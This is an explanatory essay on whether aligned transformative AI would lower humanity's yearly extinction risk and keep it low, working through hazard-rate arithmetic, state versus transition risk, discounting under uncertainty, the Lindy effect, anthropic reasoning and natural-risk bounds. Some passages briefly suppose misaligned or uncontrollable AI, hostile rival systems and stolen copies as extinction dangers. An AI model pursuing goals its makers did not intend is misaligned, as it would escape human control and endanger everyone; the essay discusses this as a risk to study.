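# Human survival after transformative AI: whether the yearly risk of extinction would fall, and stay low

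## The claim, and how a yearly risk of extinction adds up

Researchers who study human extinction disagree about what would happen to the risk after humanity built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Some argue that the risk is unusually high now because people have acquired the means to destroy themselves and may soon build machines they cannot control. In their view, building AGI is a danger that humanity faces only once, and perhaps the largest of all. But if the AGI pursues the goals its makers intended, they expect it to help remove the other dangers and prevent new ones, so that the yearly chance of extinction becomes very low and stays there for thousands or even millions of years.

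*Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report by David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets out a strong form of this claim and lists eighteen premises it might need. Many concern how good a long future would be and how much it should count morally. Five bear directly on the yearly risk. The AI must be capable enough to deal with every other threat to humanity's survival. It must stop hostile AI from arising later, and stay aligned itself indefinitely. People with bad aims must never get control of it. And there must be no unforeseen danger that catches both humans and AI unprepared.

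Bernard also described futures in which the claim turns out false even though AGI goes well at first. AI might make the world richer without making it safer. It might speed up fields such as bioengineering so much that new dangers arrive faster than anyone can manage them. Or humanity might survive the present danger with AI's help, then go extinct in a later one. He thought it reasonable to give the whole set of premises a low probability, but the set includes moral premises, so that low probability does not apply to the claim about yearly risk alone.

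### Extinction, AGI and alignment

Extinction means that all humans die and leave no human descendants. Whether digital minds or heavily altered descendants would count as survivors is a separate question, and some of the answers depend on it.

Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) uses it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could come about through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Ord gave examples of the last two in an interview with Andy Fitch: a disaster that damages the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never falls.

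Most published estimates are of the risk of existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and other outcomes, so each estimate is an upper limit on how likely its author should think extinction is. The two risks can also move in opposite directions. For example, a world tyranny with perfect surveillance might make extinction very unlikely, but it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

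The definition of AGI above is demanding. It is close to the one in a 2016 survey that Ord described to Fitch, which asked machine-learning researchers when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines transformative AI more loosely, as AI that brings on a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI could still be worse than people at many tasks. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means a mind much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Bernard writes about transformative AI and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* is about superintelligence, so the arguments of one do not automatically apply to the other. A superintelligence might be able to protect humanity in ways that AI of roughly human ability could not.

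Aligned AI reliably pursues the goals its makers meant it to have. This definition doesn't specify whose goals those are or whether they are good. An intent-aligned AI does what its operators want, while an AI with good values aims at what is good and would presumably refuse to help a user design a plague. Rethink Priorities treats this difference as one of the weak points of the claim, because an obedient AI offers no protection from the people it obeys. Terrorists might get hold of one, or its owners might use it to take a larger share of the world's wealth. An AI with good values would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide what those values were, and a mistake might be hard to correct afterwards.

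### What a constant yearly risk does over time

The hazard rate, written *h*, is the probability of extinction in a given year, provided that humanity has survived to the start of that year. Suppose that it is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through two is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and the chance of getting through *t* years is 1 − *h* multiplied by itself *t* times. When *h* is small, 1 − *h* is almost exactly equal to exp(−*h*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. So the probability of surviving for *t* years is, to a very close approximation,

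S(*t*) = exp(−*ht*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with humanity in the place of a single atom. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, points out that a constant rate of risk always produces an exponential survival curve. The probability of survival depends only on the product of *h* and *t*. When that product is 1, the probability is 37%, whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year for a thousand years or 1 in 1 million a year for a million years. The average time to extinction is 1/*h* years, but survival becomes less likely than not after about 0.69/*h* years.

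| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | nil |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | nil |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | over 99.9% | 99.99% | 99% |

("Nil" stands for a chance smaller than 1 in 10⁴³.)

Whether a yearly risk is low depends on the period considered. A risk of 1 in 10,000, as in the second row, is low over the next thousand years, which humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving. At the same yearly risk, humanity would have a little better than one chance in three of surviving ten thousand years, about as long as people have farmed, and almost no chance of surviving a million. As a rule of thumb, a 99% chance of lasting *t* years requires a yearly risk no higher than 1 in 100*t*, which for a million years is 1 in 100 million. Ord expects the Earth to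 remain habitable for roughly a billion years, and a 99% chance of lasting that long would require a yearly risk no higher than 1 in 100 billion.

Ord's best guess is that humanity has about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 550 a year. If that yearly risk never changed, humanity would have a 16% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a thousand years and about 1 chance in 80 million of avoiding one for ten thousand.

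Suppose that aligned AI cut that risk a hundredfold, to about 1 in 55,000 a year. The chance of surviving a thousand years would rise to 98%, and ten thousand years to 83%, but the chance of surviving a million years would still be only about 1 in 80 million. For a 99% chance of surviving a million years, the original risk would have to fall by a factor of more than 100,000. Somebody can therefore be quite optimistic that AI would make humanity safer and still reject the claim when it is made about a million years.

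All this assumes a constant yearly risk, which few people expect. The risk adds up differently over time if it keeps falling or if its true level is uncertain.

### Dangers met once and dangers that remain

Some dangers do not fit the idea of a yearly risk. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, and many writers now call step risks transition risks. According to *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction, although the philosopher Nick Beckstead had touched on it in 2013.

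A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time humanity spends in that condition. Asteroids are the standard example. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a large one is slightly more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another, and it does not generally grow if the passage takes longer.

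In the formula, a state risk is part of *h*. A transition risk is a single blow: if the transition has a probability *p* of killing everyone, it multiplies the chance of survival once by 1 − *p*, and that is the end of its effect. Sandberg models it as an impulse, a spike in the hazard rate with no width. For a world that goes through one such transition and then lives with a constant yearly risk,

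S(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × exp(−*ht*)

If building AGI carries a 10% chance of extinction and the yearly risk afterwards is 1 in 100 million, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. With a state risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of extinction reaches 10%, the same as in the transition, after about 1,050 years. If humanity survives, it faces the same 10% risk again over the next 1,050 years, and so on. Even a modest state risk is therefore far more dangerous than the transition over a long period, although the transition is the greater danger over a short one.

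People who believe in a safe period after AGI treat AGI mainly as a transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives the usual reasoning, which it applies to superintelligence. It argues that the total risk rises sharply when the first such system appears and then levels off, because the system either has caused a catastrophe that leaves nothing more to lose or is aligned. An aligned system would pose no threat itself and would have the power to eliminate the remaining threats. The paper presents both claims as following from the definition of an aligned superintelligence. The definition does more or less imply that the system is harmless, for as long as it stays aligned and its operators mean well, but it doesn't imply that the system could remove every other threat. How much a very intelligent system could prevent depends on what the threats are and on what people allow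 it to do.

Nuclear weapons are a reason for caution about calling AI "mainly a transition risk". The first atomic test in 1945 was also a transition, and humanity came through it, but it left a state risk that continues today. AGI could also leave lasting risks, such as stolen copies, rival systems with other goals, or weapons that AI helped somebody invent. If it did, part of the danger of AI would belong in *h*, where it would accumulate, and the description would be too optimistic.

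The distinction also affects how quickly humanity should act. A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition as soon as possible, while a transition risk creates no general presumption for or against delay, as the EA Forum entry observes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that an extra year of alignment research would cut the danger from superintelligence by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, natural threats add about 0.0001% a year (1 in 10,000 a century), so waiting would clearly be better if they were the only other danger. The strongest reason to hurry is that other risky inventions, above all in synthetic biology, might arrive first, and humanity might handle them badly without AI's help. Whether waiting is better depends heavily on the one-point figure, which is a guess.

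### From Sagan to Shulman

The idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period is older than the modern concern with AI. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. The astronomer Carl Sagan named the period the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined a progression that might be common to many planets, in which life appears, becomes intelligent, discovers science, and very quickly builds devices that can alter a world. Some civilisations then "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive the time of perils, while others perish. Sagan added that the technology that allows a species to wipe itself out also allows it to travel to other planets, so the two abilities arrive within the same few centuries.

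Parfit returned to the subject in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where he called the present "the hinge of history" and said that humanity, if it acted wisely, would survive its most dangerous and decisive period. In the same passage, which the EA Forum's *hinge of history* reproduces, he added that humanity's descendants could go elsewhere if necessary. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that Parfit was wrong about the hinge. Their dispute is largely about how much influence people have today compared with people at other times, so one can agree with MacAskill and still think that the yearly risk is high now and will fall.

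Ord estimates that the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century was about 1 in 100, or 1 in 10,000 a year. This is well below his estimate of 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe in this century. He expects the risk to be higher still in later centuries if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. He concludes that this period of high risk will probably end within a few centuries, because humanity could not survive many centuries of it.

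If the numbers are roughly right, it follows that the high risk will end, but extinction is one way it could end. It does not follow that the risk will fall while there are still people to benefit. Ord believes it will, because the dangers come from human action and people can address them. He calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. To reach it, he stresses wisdom, foresight and better institutions, and he treats AI mainly as one of the dangers.

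The researcher Carl Shulman put more weight on technology. "The discount rate is not zero", a post on the EA Forum, argued that the possibility of extinction was a reason to give the distant future less weight. In a comment on 2 September 2022, Shulman replied that the rate of extinction or existential catastrophe would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, if civilisation survived that long. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists his seven reasons. Only the last two mention AI, though an AGI that could do scientific research would presumably make the others apply sooner.

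1. Wealth and technology will make civilisation immune to natural disasters.
2. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation, available everywhere, will make it immune to biological threats.
3. Advanced technology will protect countries that stay out of a nuclear war from nuclear winter, the cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun.
4. Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, which can then regrow after a disruption.
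5. Colonies in space will keep a local disaster from being a total one.
6. Aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, and many other threats.
7. Advanced technology will make stable policies possible, such as AI police systems that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years, and the world will probably settle into some stable arrangement.

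## How the long-run chance of survival depends on the path of the risk

Shulman predicted that the yearly risk of extinction would approach zero within a few centuries. Whether humanity could last indefinitely would also depend on how fast the risk fell, because a risk that approaches zero too slowly still makes extinction certain eventually.

### When survival without end is possible

Write *h*₁ for the hazard rate in the first year, *h*₂ for the hazard rate in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ). When the yearly risks are small, this is very nearly

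S(*t*) = exp(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₜ))

As with a constant risk, the chance of survival depends only on the total risk. A total of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, and a total of 5 leaves less than 1%.

As *t* grows without end, the chance of survival shrinks to zero if the total grows without limit. If the total levels off at some finite value *H*, humanity has a chance of about exp(−*H*) of never going extinct, provided that extinction is not certain in any single year. Ord (2023) mentions this possibility in a footnote to *The Lindy Effect*. The standard definition of a hazard rate excludes it by assuming that everything ends eventually.

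The three paths compared here all start at a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the risk stays constant, every year adds the same amount to the total of the yearly risks, so the total has no limit. The same is true of any constant risk above zero.

The risk might instead shrink as the danger ages, so that in year *t* it equals *a*/*t* for some constant *a*. If *a* = 0.1, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 when the danger is 100 years old, 1 in 2,000 at 200 years, 1 in 4,000 at 400 and 1 in 8,000 at 800. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so each of these periods adds the same amount (about 0.07) to the sum of the yearly risks, which grows without limit. The chance of surviving from year *s* to year *t* is (*s*/*t*) raised to the power *a*. This chance approaches zero so slowly that humanity, starting from year 100, would still have a 20% chance of being around after a billion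 years. Lifetimes that follow this pattern have a Pareto distribution. *The Lindy effect* (2012), a blog post, gives the distribution's hazard as *c*/*t* and contrasts it with the constant hazard of an atom and the rising hazard of a human being.

If the chance of extinction instead halves every century, it falls from 10% in the first century to about 5% in the second, about 2.5% in the third, and so on. The total then levels off at about 0.21, and humanity has roughly an 81% chance of surviving forever. Nearly all the danger comes early, so if humanity survives the first five centuries, its chance of never going extinct is above 99%.

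*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a shortcut for paths of this kind. If the chance of surviving each period is the previous period's chance raised to a power *b* between 0 and 1, the infinite future carries as much risk as 1/(1 − *b*) periods at the starting level. For a risk that starts at 10% a century and halves each century, *b* is ½, so the whole future is as dangerous as two centuries at 10% each, and the chance of surviving it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

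| Years from now | Constant risk | Risk falling as *a*/*t* | Risk halving every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 63% | 81% |
| 1 million | nil | 40% | 81% |
| 1 billion | nil | 20% | 81% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

Redundancy is one thing that could make a risk fall that quickly. *Survival Strategies* gives the example of someone who keeps important data on one hard drive and later copies it to others in independent locations. Suppose each drive has a 10% chance of failing in any year, and the owner adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail. The yearly chance of losing everything is then 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, which gives the data an 89% chance of lasting forever, even though the individual drives never become more reliable.

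This works only if the drives fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some event that destroys all of them at once, the total grows without limit again. The chance of keeping the data for 10,000 years drops to about 33%, and the chance of keeping it forever drops to zero.

People disagree about whether to assume a minimum below which the risk never falls, often called a floor. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion thread, concerns a model of the time of perils in which the risk drops to 1 in 10,000 a year and stays there. One participant objected that this amounts to assuming that no technologically advanced civilisation can last very long. The model also implies that a civilisation that has survived two million years is still as likely as ever to die the next year. Someone replied that the same floor gives a 99% chance of surviving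 each century, and that the risk might rise in future instead of decaying. Both are right about what the floor implies, the objection over very long periods and the reply over a single century.

For any finite period, though, a low enough constant risk is sufficient, such as 1 in 100 million a year for a million years, even though its total over all time is infinite. Any fixed risk must therefore kill everyone eventually, but this is a weak objection to the claim that AGI could make humanity safe for a very long time. A finite total doesn't guarantee good odds either. If the chance of extinction in the first century were 90%, and the total for each later century were half that for the century before, humanity would have a 1% chance of surviving forever.

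### When nobody knows the rate

All these calculations assume that the path of the risk is known. Nobody knows it, and uncertainty about the rate has a surprisingly large effect on the long-run chance of survival.

Suppose that the yearly risk is constant, with even odds that it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 million. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 50%, because it would almost certainly die out in that time at the higher rate and almost certainly survive at the lower one. Putting the average of the two rates, about 1 in 2,000, into the formula would wrongly give a 0.7% chance.

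| Years survived | Chance of getting this far | Chance that the rate is 1 in 1,000, given survival | Average yearly risk, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 27% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.7% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.005% | 1 in 18 million |
| 100,000 | 50% | nil | 1 in 100 million |

Neither possible rate changes over the first 10,000 years, but the average yearly risk falls by a factor of about 9,000 because survival is evidence about which rate is the true one. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would probably have died out long before the end of that period, so the longer humanity survives, the less likely it is that the risk is that high.

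The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the same mathematics for the problem of valuing money in the distant future. At an interest rate *r*, a dollar due in *t* years is worth exp(−*rt*) dollars today, a number called the discount factor. Because nobody knows what interest rates will be centuries from now, Weitzman (1998) argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that one should average the discount factors over the possible rates, not the rates themselves. The effective discount rate then declines over time towards the lowest possible rate.

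In his proof, the effective rate at time *t* is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its original probability multiplied by its discount factor. For any higher rate *r*, the ratio of its weight to that of the lowest rate, *r*₁, is proportional to exp(−(*r* − *r*₁)*t*). This ratio approaches zero as *t* grows, so in the limit the lowest rate has all the weight. Weitzman also showed that, if each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under those weights. Once one rate has nearly all the weight, the variance is small and the effective rate almost stops falling.

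As Ord observes, the same mathematics applies to an unknown constant hazard rate. Every step of the proof still works if "yearly risk" replaces "interest rate" and "probability of survival" replaces "discount factor".

Shulman relied on Weitzman's result in his reply to "The discount rate is not zero", which had put the expected remaining length of human existence at about 8,200 years. He argued that if humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a safe and stable condition, its life expectancy is very long, and on a logarithmic scale almost as long as if it were certain to get there. Doubt about whether the safe condition is attainable reduces life expectancy by a constant factor rather than causing exponential decay. If a civilisation in that condition would last 100 million years on average, the chance of reaching it would have to be below 1 in 12,000 for humanity's life expectancy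 to be as low as 8,200 years. Few people could justify being so confident that humanity will never reach it.

The arithmetic seems right, but life expectancy is a poor guide to what will probably happen. In the worked example, the expected time to extinction is about 50 million years, but humanity has an even chance of dying out within about 9,300 years. The average is that long almost entirely because of the half of cases in which the lower rate is true. Shulman's argument is a good reason not to dismiss the distant future, but a much weaker reason to expect humanity to survive that long.

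The argument also holds only if the low rate is permanent. Suppose the yearly risk were reset at random every century, with equal odds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million. The average risk would be the same as if it were set once and for all, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 0.8% instead of 50%, because nearly every run of a hundred centuries would contain dozens of dangerous ones. Weitzman recognised a similar limit on his result. If interest rates tend to drift back towards a long-run mean, but very slowly, the lowest rate may apply to the coming centuries but not to more distant millennia.

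Shulman thinks the world will probably move between unstable conditions until it reaches a stable one, and then stay there. Suppose that in each century humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct, a 10% chance of becoming permanently safe, and an 80% chance of neither. Its long-run chance of survival is then 50%. But if the safe condition broke down every 10,000 years on average, humanity would face the same 50% risk of extinction nearly a hundred times in a million years, and would have practically no chance of surviving that long. Long-run survival therefore depends heavily on whether anything could make safety last.

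### The dispute between Gollier and Weitzman

Weitzman's result started a long argument among economists, but the argument was about the value of money, so it doesn't cast doubt on the 50% in the worked example.

The economist Christian Gollier found that an equally natural method gave the opposite answer. Suppose that the interest rate will be either 1% or 5%, with even odds, and that an investment costs $1 now and pays $10 in a hundred years. Weitzman's method converts the $10 into today's money at each rate and takes the average, which is $1.87. This is more than $1, so the investment is worth making. Gollier's method instead calculates what the $1 would grow to in the bank over the same hundred years. It would grow to $2.72 at the lower rate and $148 at the higher one, or about $76 on average. This is far more than $10, so the investment is not worth making. Under Gollier's method, the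 effective rate rises over time towards the highest possible rate.

Gollier and Weitzman settled the matter together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They admitted that each had at first defended his method only by intuition. Neither method accounted for an extra dollar being worth more to people when they are poor than when they are rich. Once the probabilities are adjusted for this, the two methods give the same discount rate. That rate falls over time towards the lowest possible one, provided that the differences between the possible rates are lasting. Freeman (2010) also sided with Weitzman, and proved that Gollier's original rule can lead a planner to reject projects that would raise expected utility.

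If two hazard rates are equally likely, the overall probability of survival is the average of the two survival probabilities. This follows from the ordinary rules of probability, because exp(−*ht*) is itself a probability. Calculating it doesn't require deciding whether to value something now or later. The equivalent of Gollier's method would be to average exp(*ht*), which is greater than 1 and so isn't a probability. The chance of surviving 10,000 years in the example would still be 50% even if every economist had come to agree with Gollier's original rule.

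### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that came out three years ago. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after Lindy's, a deli in an anecdote about comedians' careers. The writer Nassim Taleb later took the effect as a sign that things that survive shocks grow more robust.

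Ord shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate is enough to make the average hazard fall over time. Suppose that an object's hazard rate is constant and could equally well be anything from zero up to some maximum *K*. When *t* is large, the object's chance of surviving for *t* years is close to 1/(*Kt*), and its average hazard, given that it has survived so far, is close to 1/*t*. This is the path *a*/*t* with *a* equal to 1. A participant in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* applied the same idea to humanity. If the risk of extinction per century is constant but could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%, the chance of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, 1/4 in the third if it survives the second, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is 1/(*n* + 1). The participant more or less conceded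 that the flat spread from 0 to 100% was chosen for convenience and is nobody's considered opinion.

The average hazard can fall even when every possible hazard is rising. If the hazard is *k* × *t*, so that the object gets steadily more fragile, and *k* is uncertain in the same way, the average hazard among survivors approaches 2/*t*, which still falls over time. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age. It also fades if the hazard has a floor. Once survival has ruled out all the higher rates, the average settles at the floor and the chance of survival decays exponentially.

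Ord distinguishes evidential gains in robustness from causal ones. In the evidential kind, he writes, "the change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." His example is a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life. The longer a sample goes without decaying, the longer an observer should expect it to keep lasting, even though the sample itself has not changed.

The claim about AGI is that aligned AI would cause the yearly risk to fall, whatever that risk is now. Suppose humanity builds AGI and then survives for a thousand years. Historians could reasonably conclude that the risk had been lower than their ancestors feared. They could not conclude from survival alone that AGI had lowered it, because survival would be just as likely if the risk had been low all along. For the same reason, nobody can count on the decline in the average for protection. In the worked example, the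 average falls to 1 in 18 million, but humanity goes extinct before then in half of all possible histories.

Ord notes that one could distinguish the two kinds of gain by running repeated experiments on a single object or by inspecting it closely. Nobody can rerun human history, so the remaining option is to inspect each danger and ask what would change it.

Some people have tried to forecast humanity's survival from its age alone. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reasoned that, without evidence to the contrary, people should assume they are observing a thing at a random point in its lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. *Theories and Models* reports that this gives the human species between 5,100 and about 7.8 million more years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that the rule follows from Gott's principle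 only when the present age is unknown, and that it then has no predictive power. It argues that once the age is known, the observer is no longer at a random moment, and ordinary probability theory doesn't support the rule.

Estimates of the yearly risk also depend on which years are counted. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that a run of *n* successes will end at the next trial. If each year of survival is a success, next year's risk of extinction is about 1 in 200,000 based on the roughly 200,000 years the human species has survived, but about 1 in 82 based on only the eighty or so years since the first nuclear weapons. Neither number deserves much trust, because the longer record is very weak evidence about weapons that didn't exist for most of it, and the shorter one is too short to rule out much.

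### How much the assumed path decides

Two people who agree about the chance of extinction by 2100 can disagree widely about the distant future, because a forecast that stops at 2100 doesn't show how the risk changes afterwards. Suppose the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1%. If the danger vanishes in 2100, the risk over the next thousand years is also 1%. If the yearly risk never changes, it is about 13%. If the yearly risk doubles every 74 years, extinction within the thousand years is practically certain.

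Sepulveda-Jimenez has tried to measure this effect, in a paper on the probability that civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. He calls the question "deliberately ill-posed" and answers it under three different assumptions about how the hazard behaves:

- a time of perils, in which a dangerous period gives way to a safer one;
- a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves at random between phases while several causes of collapse compete to end it;
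- a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how far technological capability and governance have each developed.

He started with prior probabilities for the various rates and let the rates be correlated, so that a world with one high risk would tend to have others. Only the natural background rate had an empirical basis, a limit that other researchers had derived from how long humanity has survived. He then updated the priors using forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise.

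The median probability of collapse within 1,000 years was about 1% in the safest case, which he labels "post-alignment", and about 49% in the causal model. Spread evenly, those are yearly risks of about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,500. The difference between the models' estimates was larger than the uncertainty within any one model. After he accounted for the difference between extinction and unrecoverable collapse, the forecasts barely changed his priors. He concludes that any single figure for the long-run risk mostly reflects the model structure its author chose.

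The paper is listed on an aggregator of research abstracts with no journal or date, and its abstract gives no values for the priors, so its 1% and 49% should carry little weight as estimates. The two figures may also measure different things. The label "post-alignment" suggests that the lower one assumes successful alignment, in which case part of the gap comes from that assumption and not from the shape of the hazard. The general conclusion is more reliable than the numbers because it follows from the formula for survival and doesn't depend on the quality of the paper's models.

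## Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural threats

Humanity's long survival limits how large the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural threats can be, because humans have always faced them. That survival record is weak evidence about the risk from modern weapons.

### What 200,000 years of survival imply

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If their yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, *h*, was constant, their chance of surviving this long was exp(−200,000*h*). That chance would have been 10% with a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million with a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000.

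Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this calculation to set upper limits on the yearly risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. They have modest confidence that the risk is below 1 in 87,000 and are nearly certain that it is below 1 in 14,000. The limits are lower if the calculation starts from an earlier date.

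| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that would give a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that would give a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

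The bottom row is less reliable than it looks, because a genus can survive after losing most of its species. All the figures are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. They also show only how well each rate fits the record, so someone with strong independent reasons to believe in a higher rate could still believe it.

The extinction rates of other species give no such reason. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report fossil estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. The typical human-like species lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossils. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a vertebrate background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, which is 1 in 500,000 a year. All of these rates are well below 1 in 87,000. The mammal and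 vertebrate rates are slightly above 1 in 870,000, but humans are more numerous and widespread than most animals and eat a more varied diet.

Ord estimates natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 a century, or about 1 in 1 million a year. This excludes naturally arising pandemics, which he estimates separately because modern society has changed how they start and spread. He says any of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, calls even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject, but accepts that the evidence on asteroids is better than the evidence on most other risks.

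### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Nobody could find a catastrophe in Earth's past that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to look for it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on past frequencies will therefore understate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. If so, humanity's 200,000 years of survival might reflect luck rather than low risk, since anyone looking back would see a history of survival either way.

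Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step to their model, in which a species takes a random amount of time to become able to study its own past. They then calculated how likely a 200,000-year record would be for a species that completes this step. If the step is equally likely to happen at any time, the correction raises their limits by less than a factor of two, even if the step takes billions of years on average. When extinction comes quickly, only species that develop this ability quickly survive to use it. For example, if extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the few species that completed it would usually have existed for only about 1,000 years.

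The correction can be large only if observers always need about the same long time to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on events on Earth. She learns that humans have lasted 200,000 years and reasonably concludes that their risk of extinction is low. Humans have the same evidence, so they should draw the same conclusion.

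Thomas argues that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it for granted that humans had survived long enough to become observers, when that survival is itself evidence of a low risk. The probability of all the evidence is *F* × exp(−200,000*h*), where *F* is the chance that humans would have become observers by now if they survived. *F* doesn't depend on the extinction rate *h*, so it cancels out when comparing two possible rates. Thomas admits that philosophers disagree about how to treat evidence of one's own existence. But unless observers develop on a nearly fixed schedule, the disagreement makes little practical difference, because the corrected limits are within a factor of two of the originals.

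Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that the people who survived those 200,000 years did not depend on power grids or global supply chains. A solar storm like the one in 1859 would have done them almost no harm, but could do great damage today. Baum also counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which a small asteroid prompted some military reaction, and worries that somebody could mistake such an asteroid for a nuclear attack.

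Baum is probably right that humanity's long record of surviving natural hazards is weak evidence about the collapse of civilisation. It is better evidence about extinction, because a few survivors could live as their ancestors did. Baum makes an exception for a future in which survival depends on subsistence farming but nobody is a subsistence farmer. An economy in which machines grew all the food might come close to that.

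### Disasters that block the sun

Humans live in so many places that few natural events could reach all of them. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce to cause extinction. Large impacts and eruptions might do this by filling the upper atmosphere with dust or sulphur compounds, which would block sunlight for years and end harvests nearly everywhere.

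Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates that asteroids at least one kilometre wide hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and those at least five kilometres wide about once in 6 million. They doubt that the smaller ones would threaten extinction. Astronomers have already found most near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide without AGI. heise online's *Planetary Defense* gives 877 known, and *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди*, a 2026 article from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, puts the expected total at about 934. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* reports that none of the known ones is a concern for the foreseeable future. That does not cover a million years, over which orbits change and new objects arrive. Comets are harder to catalogue, and Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* notes that they often come from the outer Solar System with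 very little warning.

In 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing a half-tonne probe called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 32 minutes. The astronomer David Jewitt, quoted in the Bulgarian article, estimated that moving an asteroid ten times larger by the same small amount would take 1,000 such probes. Mass grows with the cube of width, so a five-kilometre asteroid would take about 30,000. An economy of AI-run factories could perhaps build that many, and with decades of warning a much smaller push would be enough. A comet discovered a year before impact would be much harder to deflect.

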